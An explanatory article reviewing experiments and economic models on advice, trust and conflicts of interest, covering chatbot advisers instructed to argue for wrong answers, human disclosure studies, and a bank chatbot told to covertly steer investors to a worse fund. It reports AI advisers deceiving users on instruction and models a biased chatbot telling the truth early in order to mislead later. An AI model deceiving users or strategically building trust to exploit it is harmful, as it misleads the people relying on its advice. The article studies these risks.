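Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. Many of the right answers were counterintuitive. One question asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. In a pilot study, only 19% of people correctly answered that it falls, and average accuracy across the 30 questions was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

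Participants then discussed five of the questions with the adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the instructions, they warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

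The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. Whatever its record, it agreed with the participant's initial answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers counted how many switched to its answer.

### Learning with feedback

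In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. They were very unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21%, and the adviser gave about half of them the right answer.

People who are this unsure might change their answer without any advice. Jones and colleagues estimated how often this would happen as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence. The formula treats someone with 20% confidence as guessing 80% of the time. Half of those guesses would land on the other option if they guessed again, so they would switch 40% of the time by chance. The chance rate averaged 40% in Experiment 1.

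| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Switched to its answer in the fifth | Rated reliability (1 to 7) | Rated frequency of errors (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 2.5 | 5.6 |

Participants learned from the feedback, but an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded more of them than chance would explain, even though its record gave them no reason to switch. When there are only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite of what it recommends. The adviser disagreed with every participant in the fifth conversation, so those who expected it to be wrong again should have kept their own answer. Those who switched presumably found its arguments more convincing than its record.

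Across all three groups, participants' average confidence in the fifth answer rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, but their accuracy did not improve (51% before and 47% after).

The always-wrong adviser lost influence over the first four conversations. When it disagreed with participants, it persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Its success rose again in the fifth, probably because participants were unsure of their answers to that question but had been sure of their earlier answers. In all four experiments, participants were easier to persuade when they were less confident.

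### Learning without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the design with 128 students who never learned the right answers. In the fifth conversation, students switched about equally often whatever the adviser's record, with 90% switching if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

Participants could not tell the advisers apart by how often they agreed with them, because every adviser agreed with two of the participant's confident answers and disagreed with two. The always-right and always-wrong advisers therefore differed only in their arguments. Outside the laboratory, someone who is usually right when they feel sure could learn to distrust an adviser that keeps contradicting them. Jones and colleagues cite Pescetelli and Yeung, who found that people could learn an adviser's quality in roughly this way. That method would not have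 worked well with these questions, though, because participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

Participants did notice some of the errors. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, 83% switched to the always-right adviser's answers but only 53% to the always-wrong adviser's. They also rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often, but they didn't follow it any less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

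Many chatbot users are closer to this situation than to Experiment 1. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things, and some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer.

### Giving up a confident, correct answer

Experiment 3 made the adviser's task harder. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Only about 3% would have switched by chance. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and either to have conversations or to see only a hint, which was a single message that named an answer without giving reasons.

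| Feedback and adviser's record | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, always right before | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, always wrong before | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, always right before | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, always wrong before | 48% | 16% |

Conversations were more persuasive than hints, at 42% overall compared with 17%. But with feedback, a good record helped both, and the researchers found no clear difference on their main measure between how much it helped conversations and how much it helped hints. Participants may have just learned that the source was usually right, without the conversations building any special trust.

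The difference between the two "no feedback" figures for conversations, 38% and 48%, could be chance. With feedback, a previously accurate adviser talked two thirds of participants out of a right answer they had been almost certain about. Feedback protected people from the adviser that had always been wrong, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to a false answer from the one that had always been right.

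Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and "is lost rather than gained". This fits the high rates of switching in Experiment 2 and in many first conversations. But the gap between 38% and 67% suggests that people can also gain trust when they see an adviser proved right.

### AI advisers compared with other participants

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. The researchers recruited adults online and used only two track records, always right and right half the time. They gave both the human advisers and GPT-5 an answer to argue for. Participants were as confident in their initial answers to the final question as to the earlier ones, with an average of 90%.

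Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In the fifth conversation, where it always disagreed, the results were:

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
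| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

A good track record helped the AI adviser but made no clear difference for the human one. Participants weren't told whether their adviser was an AI system or a person. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% recognised it as an AI system, while those who talked to a person were about equally likely to guess AI or human. Whether they took a human adviser for an AI made no clear difference to whether they switched, so a preference for machines is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

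The quality of the arguments is a more likely explanation. The human advisers had no special knowledge and often had to defend an answer they had not chosen themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A human adviser could therefore be right every time and still seem ill-informed. GPT-5 was more persuasive than untrained members of the public, but this is weak evidence of how it would compare with paid professionals.

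### When the truth is more persuasive

Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments to see whether AI advisers did better when they argued for the truth. The advisers did almost equally well with true and false answers when participants started with 50% confidence in their own answer. When participants started with 90% confidence, the advisers succeeded about 17 percentage points more often with a true answer than with a false one. Participants who were right were harder to persuade when they were more confident, but confidence made less difference among those who were wrong.

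This offers little protection in everyday use, because people tend to consult chatbots when they are unsure. Participants who rated themselves as more expert on the subject were not clearly harder to persuade, though those who enjoyed effortful thinking were more resistant.

AI advisers occasionally gave up a false position. GPT-4.5 did so more often as the conversations went on, while GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. Part of the difference arose because the researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 did so most often. The rest suggests that GPT-5, the newer model, was better at sticking to its instructions, which would leave users with fewer signs that an answer is false.

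The experiments are limited because participants earned nothing extra for accuracy and had only five short conversations in one sitting, which is very different from months of use. The advisers were also defending assigned answers, so the results don't show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people.

### Mistakes and instructed deception

Participants in Experiment 1 could tell that the always-wrong adviser was unreliable, but they couldn't tell why. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the likelihood that it had made errors at 5.7 on average, and the likelihood that somebody had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer at 5.9. In fact, the adviser, GPT-4.5, could have answered correctly and was following instructions every time.

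Participants could treat four wrong answers in a row as evidence of deception, but not as proof. An adviser that was guessing would get four two-option questions wrong only one time in 16, but one that shared common misconceptions and missed 80% of such tricky questions would do so 41% of the time.

How much a user should trust an adviser's other answers depends on whether its errors are honest mistakes or deception. Suppose a shopping chatbot gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If these are honest mistakes spread evenly, the user can treat every answer as 90% reliable. But suppose the operator earns a commission on 20 of the answers, and all 10 errors are among them. Those 20 answers are 50% reliable, and the other 80 are all correct. A user who mistakes the deception for honest error will trust the commissioned answers far too much and the rest slightly too little.

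When a chatbot makes an honest mistake, it can help to ask for its working, have it check the answer or report the problem to the operator. If the operator has told it to mislead users, asking for an explanation gives it another chance to persuade them, and the operator already knows about the problem. The user then needs a source that doesn't share the operator's interest. A user who mistakes error for deception may reject a chatbot that is reliable on most subjects.

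### Why a biased adviser may tell the truth at first

The advisers in these experiments followed a script, but an adviser that planned ahead could choose when to lie. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are unknown and who can be judged only by their actions. People become credible by being consistently accurate or useful, and the model identifies when they would benefit from exploiting that reputation.

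Suppose a biased shopping assistant can earn $2 by misleading a customer about batteries, and later $60 by misleading them about a washing machine. If there is a 50% chance that the customer discovers the first lie and ignores all later advice, lying about the batteries earns the assistant $2 but loses it $30 on average. The assistant therefore does better to tell the truth about batteries, as an honest one would. If the customer won't return after buying the washing machine, the assistant has no later earnings to lose by lying about it.

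This makes a good track record hard to interpret. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that a chatbot is honest, and an honest chatbot would always be right. It then gives four right answers. If r is the chance that a biased chatbot would get each of them right, Bayes' rule gives:

P(honest | four right answers) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × r⁴) = 1 / (1 + r⁴)

| Chance that a biased adviser would give each right answer (r) | Belief that the adviser is honest after four right answers |
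|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 75% | 76% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |

Four right answers are strong evidence that an adviser is honest if a biased one would be right only half the time. But if a biased adviser would also tell the truth while little was at stake, right answers to low-stakes questions are no evidence of honesty, however many there are.

Suppose the fifth question is about an expensive purchase. A biased chatbot would recommend its sponsor's product, which suits the user half the time. The user gains $100 if the recommended product is suitable and loses $400 if it isn't. Two users have seen the same four right answers, but one is now 94% sure that the chatbot is honest and the other is still only 50% sure. The first user should think the recommendation has a 97% chance of being right, so following it has an expected gain of about $85. For the second user, the chance is 75% and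 following the recommendation has an expected loss of $25.

Experiment 3 suggests that an AI adviser could mislead people more easily by first giving them correct answers. Participants who saw the adviser proved right four times were much more likely to accept its false answer than those who saw no feedback. But participants had little reason to suspect a conflict of interest, and they might have been more careful if the adviser had been selling something.

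A right answer is stronger evidence of honesty when a biased adviser would have been likely to give a wrong one. If a biased chatbot would recommend a rival's better product only 10% of the time, and an honest one always would, a single such recommendation raises the probability that the chatbot is honest from 50% to 91%. If a biased chatbot would instead get each answer right 90% of the time, it would take 22 right answers to raise the probability that much.

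### Why an honest adviser may shade its advice

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an honest adviser that wants what the advisee wants but worries about appearing biased, because the advisee would then ignore its future advice. An honest adviser with this worry has a reason to recommend the rival's product too often.

Suppose X, a sponsored product, and Y are equally likely to be the better choice, and the adviser's evidence points to the right one 75% of the time. There is an even chance that the adviser is honest, and a biased one always recommends X. The user later finds out which product was better. If the user expects an honest adviser to report its evidence truthfully, their belief that the adviser is honest changes as follows:

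| Recommendation | Product that was better | Belief that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Either | 100% |
| X | X | 43% |
| X | Y | 20% |

Recommending X damages the adviser's reputation even when X turns out to be better, because a biased adviser always recommends X, while an honest one recommends it only 75% of the time when it is better. Recommending Y proves the adviser is honest, even if Y was the wrong choice.

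An honest adviser whose evidence favours X must therefore choose between helping the user now and being believed later. Morris measures how bad a decision is by its squared error. With the numbers above, honesty remains worthwhile until the next decision matters about 12 times as much as the current one. Morris proves that if the future matters enough, the advice conveys no information, an outcome known as babbling, because the adviser's efforts to look honest make a recommendation of Y meaningless.

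This qualifies the earlier conclusion that people need not discount advice that goes against an adviser's suspected interest. The conclusion holds for an adviser with no reputation to protect. But a chatbot whose operator wants to look impartial might recommend a rival's product even when the operator's own is better.

Concern for reputation can still benefit advisees overall, because it may make biased advisers lie less and can help advisees learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss from honest advisers distorting their advice. That loss is less likely if the adviser dislikes lying for its own sake, and it can disappear if the adviser can prove afterwards what evidence it had.

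Advisers with no stake in the decision may also distort their advice if they want to look competent. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert whose reputation depends on whether their advice proves right. Their simplest example has two possible states, and the expert receives one of two signals. If the signal is right 70% of the time on average, the expert can be truthful only when the person being advised initially gives each state a 30% to 70% chance.

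Suppose the user already thinks there is an 80% chance that X is better, and the expert's evidence favours Y. That evidence lowers the chance to 63%, so the expert is still more likely to be proved right by saying "X". An expert whose evidence favours X would say the same, so the user learns nothing and stays at 80%. An honest report would have moved the user to 90% if the evidence favoured X, or to 63% if it favoured Y. If buying X makes sense only above two thirds, the user buys it, but would not have done so if the expert had reported the evidence for Y.

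Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that experts shift their predictions towards the expected answer in several richer versions of the model, because an extreme prediction suggests that the expert has poor information. This can reverse when experts know how able they are. Better experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so experts have a reason to exaggerate if the evaluator expects them to report honestly.

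In either case, the expert may be unable to convey how sure they are. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in *Professional Advice* (1999) that an expert who wants to appear well informed can credibly reveal the direction of their evidence but not its strength. Such an expert could tell the user that X is a better choice than the user thought, but the user would learn nothing more from hearing "slightly better" or "much better". The user would also be slow to learn how able the expert is, because they see only which way each piece of evidence pointed.

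## The jar of coins: telling advisees about a human adviser's conflict of interest

Advisees find it hard to infer an adviser's motives from past answers, so regulators and professional bodies often require advisers to disclose their conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that nearly every policy on such conflicts relies partly or entirely on disclosure. In principle, an advisee who knows about the conflict can discount the advice. But in 2005, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published an experiment in which disclosure seemed to leave advisees worse off. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports the results in full.

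### The coin-jar experiment

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, each assigned to be either an adviser or an advisee throughout. Advisers examined a jar of coins up close and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter shuffled these reports and gave one to each advisee. Advisees then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and estimated its value. They did this for six jars, which held $18.16 on average.

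Advisees could earn $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, and less the further off they were. In one group, advisers were paid on the same scale, so both sides wanted an accurate estimate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the advisee's estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. Advisers in one of these two groups had to disclose the conflict in a large bold note under the advice. In the other, advisees learned nothing about the adviser's pay. All advisers recorded their own best estimate and could earn a bonus for its accuracy.

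| Average | Shared interest | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advisee's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of advisee's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Advisee's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $3 more than they believed the jar was worth, while those who had to disclose the conflict suggested about $7 more. Advisees seem to have discounted the advice more after a disclosure. Their estimates averaged $6.02 below it, compared with $3.35 without disclosure. But disclosure raised the advice by $4.00 and the discount by only $2.67, so their estimates were still $1.33 higher.

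The extra exaggeration and the increase in advisees' errors are statistically clear. The extra discounting and the higher estimates could be due to chance, and the changes in earnings fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Advisees who knew about the conflict gave estimates that averaged $18.14, which was almost exactly right, but their individual estimates were further off than those of advisees who didn't know. The average was accurate because people tend to undervalue jars of coins. Exaggeration could bring the advice closer to the truth, and a sensible discount could take the advisee further from it. Cain recalculated the errors using what advisers without a conflict believed each jar was worth, instead of its true value. The average error was still larger with disclosure, at $6.20 compared with $4.52 without it.

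### Why the warning did not protect advisees

Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. The first is strategic. An adviser who expects the advisee to subtract from the estimate can raise it further to compensate, as in Farrell and Rabin's argument about cheap talk. The second is moral licensing, in which advisers feel that biased advice is fair because they have warned the advisee.

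Follow-up experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues summarize give clearer support to moral licensing. Many of the advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected an informed advisee to dismiss an extreme suggestion. Participants also thought it less wrong for an adviser to mislead someone after disclosing the conflict.

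Advisees had to work out both how much a conflict inflates advice and how much disclosing it changes the advice. Advisers added an average of $3.32 to their own estimates when their conflict was hidden and $7.10 when it was disclosed. An advisee who knew only the first figure and subtracted it from disclosed advice would still have an estimate $3.78 above what the adviser believed.

People also find it hard to disregard a number they have seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or too low. For the population of the United States, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million. Some students read that it came from someone who wanted to push their answers up, some that it came from someone who wanted to push them down, and some that it was random. Their answers followed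 the suggestions, and the warnings had no detectable effect.

Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. They gave it less weight when they also had a second opinion from someone without a conflict, but only if they received both pieces of advice together, they knew which adviser had the conflict, and the biased advice was clearly biased.

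### House prices and the replication

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, repeated the test with house prices, which participants could judge better than the value of a jar of coins. The version in Cain's dissertation had 261 participants. Advisees had a photograph, a map and basic facts about each of four houses near the university. Advisers also knew the houses' tax valuations and the prices of similar homes. Each advisee kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand.

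| Average | Shared interest, not disclosed | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own estimate | $202,978 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Advice | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Advisee's estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Advisee's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, so this time discounting brought advisees' estimates closer to the actual prices. Disclosure led advisees to discount the advice by about $14,000 more, but it also led advisers to raise their advice by about $19,000. Advisees' estimates were not clearly higher than without disclosure, but their earnings fell by more than a third, a drop unlikely to be due to chance.

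In 2019, Sah repeated the main house-price study. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose the conflict. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed advisees' estimates, their accuracy or how much they discounted the advice, and she said the same of the original study. When she combined the two studies, however, advisees earned less when the conflict was disclosed. The effect on advisers in this kind of task therefore has much better support than the effects on advisees. Even if advisees hardly respond to a disclosure, it can still harm them by making the advice they receive more biased.

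### The pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh as advisers and advisees. Each advisee chose between two dice rolls, A and B, with different prizes. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred A. Most advisers had a conflict of interest, because they would win a roll of their own only if the advisee chose B. Some of these advisers had to disclose the conflict in writing, while others had to keep it secret. The advisee saw the prizes for both rolls and the adviser's recommendation, then chose while the adviser watched.

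When a conflicted adviser recommended B, 53% of advisees chose B if the conflict was hidden and 81% if the adviser disclosed it. Advisees trusted the advice less after a disclosure, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Unlike in the coin-jar experiment, they had the same information as the adviser, and on average they rated A's prizes as more attractive. Many apparently gave up a better prize to avoid an awkward moment. With a top prize of $50, the difference was larger, at 36% compared with 82%.

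Loewenstein and colleagues describe two sources of this pressure. In the "panhandler effect", the advisee hears "I get a prize if you choose B" as a request for help. "Insinuation anxiety" is the fear that refusing the advice will imply the adviser is corrupt. The researchers tested this anxiety in a role-play where people heard a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. When the doctor disclosed that he would gain from it, listeners trusted him less but said they would feel more uncomfortable turning him down, because doing so might suggest he was corrupt.

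### Would a machine create the same pressure?

A chatbot can't be offended and doesn't need the money, so both kinds of pressure should be weaker. In a later experiment, Sah and colleagues varied who told the advisee about the conflict and whether the adviser knew. The table shows how many advisees took B when the adviser recommended it.

| How the advisee learned about the conflict | Took B |
|---|---|
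| From the adviser | 92% |
| From the researchers, and the adviser knew this | 72% |
| From the researchers, and the adviser did not know | 47% |

The advisees all had the same information about the conflict, and they trusted the advice about equally. They differed in what the adviser could infer from a refusal. If the adviser didn't know about the disclosure, refusing could not seem accusatory or unkind. A user who rejects a chatbot's suggestion is in a similar position, because no person is waiting for the answer.

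Another of the experiments suggests that some pressure could remain. When advisees chose after the adviser had left, 59% took B if the adviser had disclosed the conflict, compared with 15% if it was hidden. The adviser was no longer watching but would still win or lose a $5 voucher. A user might feel similar pressure on learning that a chatbot's recommendation earns a commission for a particular salesperson or a small shop, but would probably feel less sympathy for a large company. People might also be polite to a chatbot out of habit, but these experiments can't show whether they are because all the advisers were human. The next section describes an experiment that tests disclosure with a bank's chatbot.

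The other problems with disclosure don't depend on how anyone feels about the adviser. Users can still anchor on a chatbot's number or misjudge how much to discount it. A chatbot may have no guilt for disclosure to relieve, but the people who write its instructions do, so a retailer that labels its recommendations as sponsored might feel freer to tell the chatbot to sell harder. Training that rewards sales could also have the same effect as strategic exaggeration, by favouring wording that overcomes the doubts that the label raises.

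### When advisers can refuse the conflict

The advisers in all these experiments had to accept the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can refuse it. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while advisees saw only a small corner of the grid. Advisees earned $5 for an estimate within 10 dots of the true number. Advisers could choose to earn $5 if the advisee was accurate, or $10 if the advisee's estimate was at least 100 dots too high.

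| | No disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average exaggeration in the advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Advisees within 10 dots | 14% | 35% |
| Advisee's average earnings | $0.71 | $1.73 |

Disclosure helped advisees here because it discouraged advisers from accepting the conflict. In a similar experiment where advisers couldn't refuse the conflict, disclosure had raised the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. Advisers who refused the conflict earned an average of $1.79, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons.

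Sah and Loewenstein then added a group of advisers who could decide whether to disclose. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. Advisees in the voluntary group learned if their adviser had chosen not to disclose, and could take this as a warning. Telling people about non-disclosure is harder to arrange in a shop, where customers may not notice a missing disclosure.

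The company that operates a chatbot, not the chatbot itself, decides whether to accept a sponsor. A disclosure rule could therefore lead the company to avoid the conflict of interest, which would protect even users who never read the disclosure. This depends on whether the company cares about looking biased, and a company that earns most of its money from sponsorship may be willing to look biased to keep it.

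Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict made advisers more aware of what they saw as their professional norm. Disclosure could therefore reduce the bias in their advice if they thought the norm was to put clients first, or increase it if they thought the norm was to put their own interests first.

Competition between advisers can limit exaggeration too. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers estimate the value of two jars of coins from photographs. Each advisee saw the average star ratings of two advisers, hired one adviser, read the estimates and chose a jar to keep. An adviser earned 75 cents for each hire and another 50 cents if the advisee then chose jar A. Advisees later gave the advisers a new rating.

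Advisers showed little bias while the conflict was hidden. When advisees knew about it, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents more, on average, if it was jar A than if it was jar B. This is a small bias for jars worth about $18, and the evidence for it is weaker in the researchers' most cautious analysis. For the same pair of estimates, advisees were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose jar A after the disclosure, perhaps because some wanted to help the adviser earn the bonus.

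The exaggeration was much smaller than in the original coin-jar experiment, which suggests that ratings and competition restrained advisers. But the comparison is loose, because advisers in the original experiment could earn up to $5.50 from an overestimate and had no ratings to protect.

### Why hiding a bias can convey more information

Disclosure can make advice less informative even when nobody feels guilty, anchors on a number or worries about giving offence. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, studied cheap talk between fully rational people and found many situations in which both sides do better if the adviser's bias stays hidden.

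In the home-insurance example, suppose the chatbot has a bias of 0.3, but the customer doesn't know its direction. The customer thinks the insurer is equally likely to want to sell a larger policy or to limit its exposure on a risky house. If the chatbot disclosed the direction, its advice would carry no information, because the bias is above the 0.25 limit, and the customer's expected loss would be 0.083.

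If the direction of the bias stays hidden, the chatbot can credibly say "more" or "less". A chatbot biased upwards says "more" whenever the customer needs over 0.2, while one biased downwards says it only when the customer needs over 0.8. The customer can't tell which kind is speaking, so they average over both possibilities and do best to buy 0.66 after "more" and 0.34 after "less".

Neither kind of chatbot gains by switching messages. The two purchases are equally far from 0.5, so the chatbot does better by saying "more" whenever its ideal purchase is above 0.5. For a chatbot biased upwards, the ideal is the customer's need plus 0.3, which is above 0.5 when the need is above 0.2. The same reasoning gives a cutoff of 0.8 for a chatbot biased downwards.

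The expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.058 for the customer and from 0.173 to 0.090 for the chatbot. Hiding the direction helps because the customer doesn't discount the advice "more" as heavily as they would if they knew the chatbot was biased upwards. In the same kind of model, Li's *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* shows that disclosing a bias of unknown direction never benefits either side.

This argument for secrecy is weaker when customers can already guess the direction of the adviser's bias, as they can with a seller who always wants them to spend more. It also assumes that the adviser can lie freely. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) considers advisers who can stay silent but can't lie. Some stay silent because they don't know the answer, and an advisee who knows about their bias may wrongly suspect them of hiding something. Disclosure therefore harms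 the advisee if the bias is small and the adviser is unlikely to know the answer. If the adviser always knows the answer, disclosure helps the advisee, because it makes it harder for a biased adviser to hide bad news by staying silent.

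## A bank's chatbot recommends the better or the worse fund

The coin-jar experiment and its successors used human advisers. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether a disclosed conflict of interest makes people more cautious about a chatbot. They asked investors to choose between two index funds, one of which was certain to pay more, and had the chatbot promote either the better fund or the worse one.

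### Why one fund always pays more

Investors received 100 experimental currency units (ECU) in each of six periods, with 400 ECU worth £1. They decided once how much of each 100 ECU, from 15 to 100, to put into an index fund. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

Investors saw the exact fees only after they had fixed this amount. Fund A took 2 ECU from each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 ECU from each payment and 3% of the final value. Both tracked the same index.

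Let S be what 1 ECU invested in every period grows to by the end. Someone who pays in x ECU per period then receives:

Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × S

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × S

For an investor who pays in 50 ECU, Fund A pays 43.68 × S and Fund B pays 42.68 × S. S depends on the market but is the same for both funds, so Fund A always pays 2.3% more. If the index rises in all six periods, the investor gets 724 ECU from Fund A or 708 from Fund B. If it falls in all six, they get 184 from Fund A or 180 from Fund B.

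The fixed fee matters less as the payment grows. At 100 ECU, Fund B is better, with 91.18 × S against 89.18 × S for Fund A. The funds are equal at 66.7 ECU, so Fund A is better for anyone who pays in 66 ECU or less and Fund B for anyone who pays in 67 or more. Because both values are multiples of the same S, a person's attitude to risk can't justify choosing the worse fund.

### Who gave the advice

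In the main part of the experiment, 300 investors chose without advice, and three groups of 600 received advice from a neutral chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human adviser.

Both chatbots used GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The researchers picked at random which fund the chatbot would promote to each investor. They told it to steer undecided investors subtly towards that fund, never to admit this, and to answer in no more than three short sentences. They didn't supply any arguments. The model was capable of giving good advice. When the researchers asked it to identify the better fund for each of 1,000 randomly drawn amounts, it was right 99% of the time.

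The researchers introduced the neutral chatbot as an AI adviser and didn't mention that it would promote a fund. They introduced the other chatbot as a service of the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that their choice affected this participant's bonus, but not how large the bonus was or which fund triggered it.

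The human advisers were other participants who could earn the same £2.50 bonus, and their investors received the same limited information about it. A smaller, exploratory group of 200 investors talked to people registered on the recruitment platform as financial advisers.

### What investors chose

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so with advice.

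| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Lay human adviser | 80% | 49% |
| Professional human adviser | 82% | 38% |

The bank's chatbot influenced investors as much as the neutral one did, and both influenced them more than lay advisers did. Professional advisers' influence was closer to that of the chatbots, and with only 200 investors, the remaining difference may be due to chance.

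Greubel and colleagues ran the treatments on different days instead of assigning investors to them at random. The groups differed somewhat, for instance in age and in where investors came from, but adjusting for these differences barely changed the results. The comparison between promoting the better and the worse fund doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomised the promoted fund within each group.

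Choosing the promoted fund at random also meant that the gains and losses from listening to a chatbot nearly cancelled out. With an even mix of good and bad promotions, about 63% of the bank chatbot's users would choose the better fund, almost the same as without advice. A real bank would not choose at random, and one that earns more from expensive funds has a reason to promote the worse one. On these figures, customers as a group benefit from the bank's chatbot only if it promotes the better fund more than about 52% of the time.

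The researchers asked investors how confident they were that they had chosen the better fund, but they don't report misled investors' answers separately. On a scale from 1 to 5, users of the neutral chatbot rated their satisfaction with its advice at 4.08 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. For the bank's chatbot, the averages were 3.98 and 3.76. The averages for the worse fund include investors who recognized the bad advice and presumably disliked it, so the investors who were misled may have been more satisfied than these averages.

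### Small and large investors

The results look different when investors are divided by how much they paid in. The table shows the share who chose the better fund.

| Adviser and promoted fund | Paid in 15 to 66 ECU (Fund A better) | Paid in 67 to 100 ECU (Fund B better) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 28% | 88% |
| Neutral chatbot, better fund | 74% | 95% |
| Bank's chatbot, better fund | 86% | 93% |
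| Lay adviser, better fund | 66% | 92% |
| Neutral chatbot, worse fund | 16% | 48% |
| Bank's chatbot, worse fund | 19% | 48% |
| Lay adviser, worse fund | 23% | 71% |

Good advice helped small investors most, while bad advice did the most harm to large investors, who had usually chosen correctly without advice and who scored higher on financial literacy. Greubel and colleagues conclude that financial literacy alone may not protect people from biased AI advice.

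However, the 88% probably overstates how well large investors understood the problem, because 72% of small investors also chose Fund B without advice, although it was the wrong fund for them. Many people in both groups may have chosen the fund with the lower percentage fee, a rule of thumb the researchers mention, which happened to give large investors the right answer. When a chatbot recommended Fund A to large investors, they may therefore have weighed its advice against this rule more often than against a calculation.

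Investors were more likely to follow the chatbots' advice when it recommended the better fund for them. When the neutral chatbot promoted Fund A, which was better for small investors and worse for large ones, 74% of small investors and 52% of large investors chose it. When it promoted Fund B, which was better for large investors, 95% of them and 84% of small investors chose it. These differences may be due as much to what investors already thought as to any checking they did.

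### Why the chatbots were more persuasive than lay advisers

Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation of the difference in influence. Investors sent chatbots and human advisers about the same number of messages, most often just one. Both kinds of adviser usually made a clear recommendation and mentioned the fees, although chatbots mentioned fees more often (91% of conversations compared with 81%). Neither the type of argument nor the style of language explained the difference.

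Human advisers scored higher on average than the chatbots on a standard measure of confident, high-status language, so the chatbots don't seem to have won by sounding more confident. Both rarely appealed to their own expertise.
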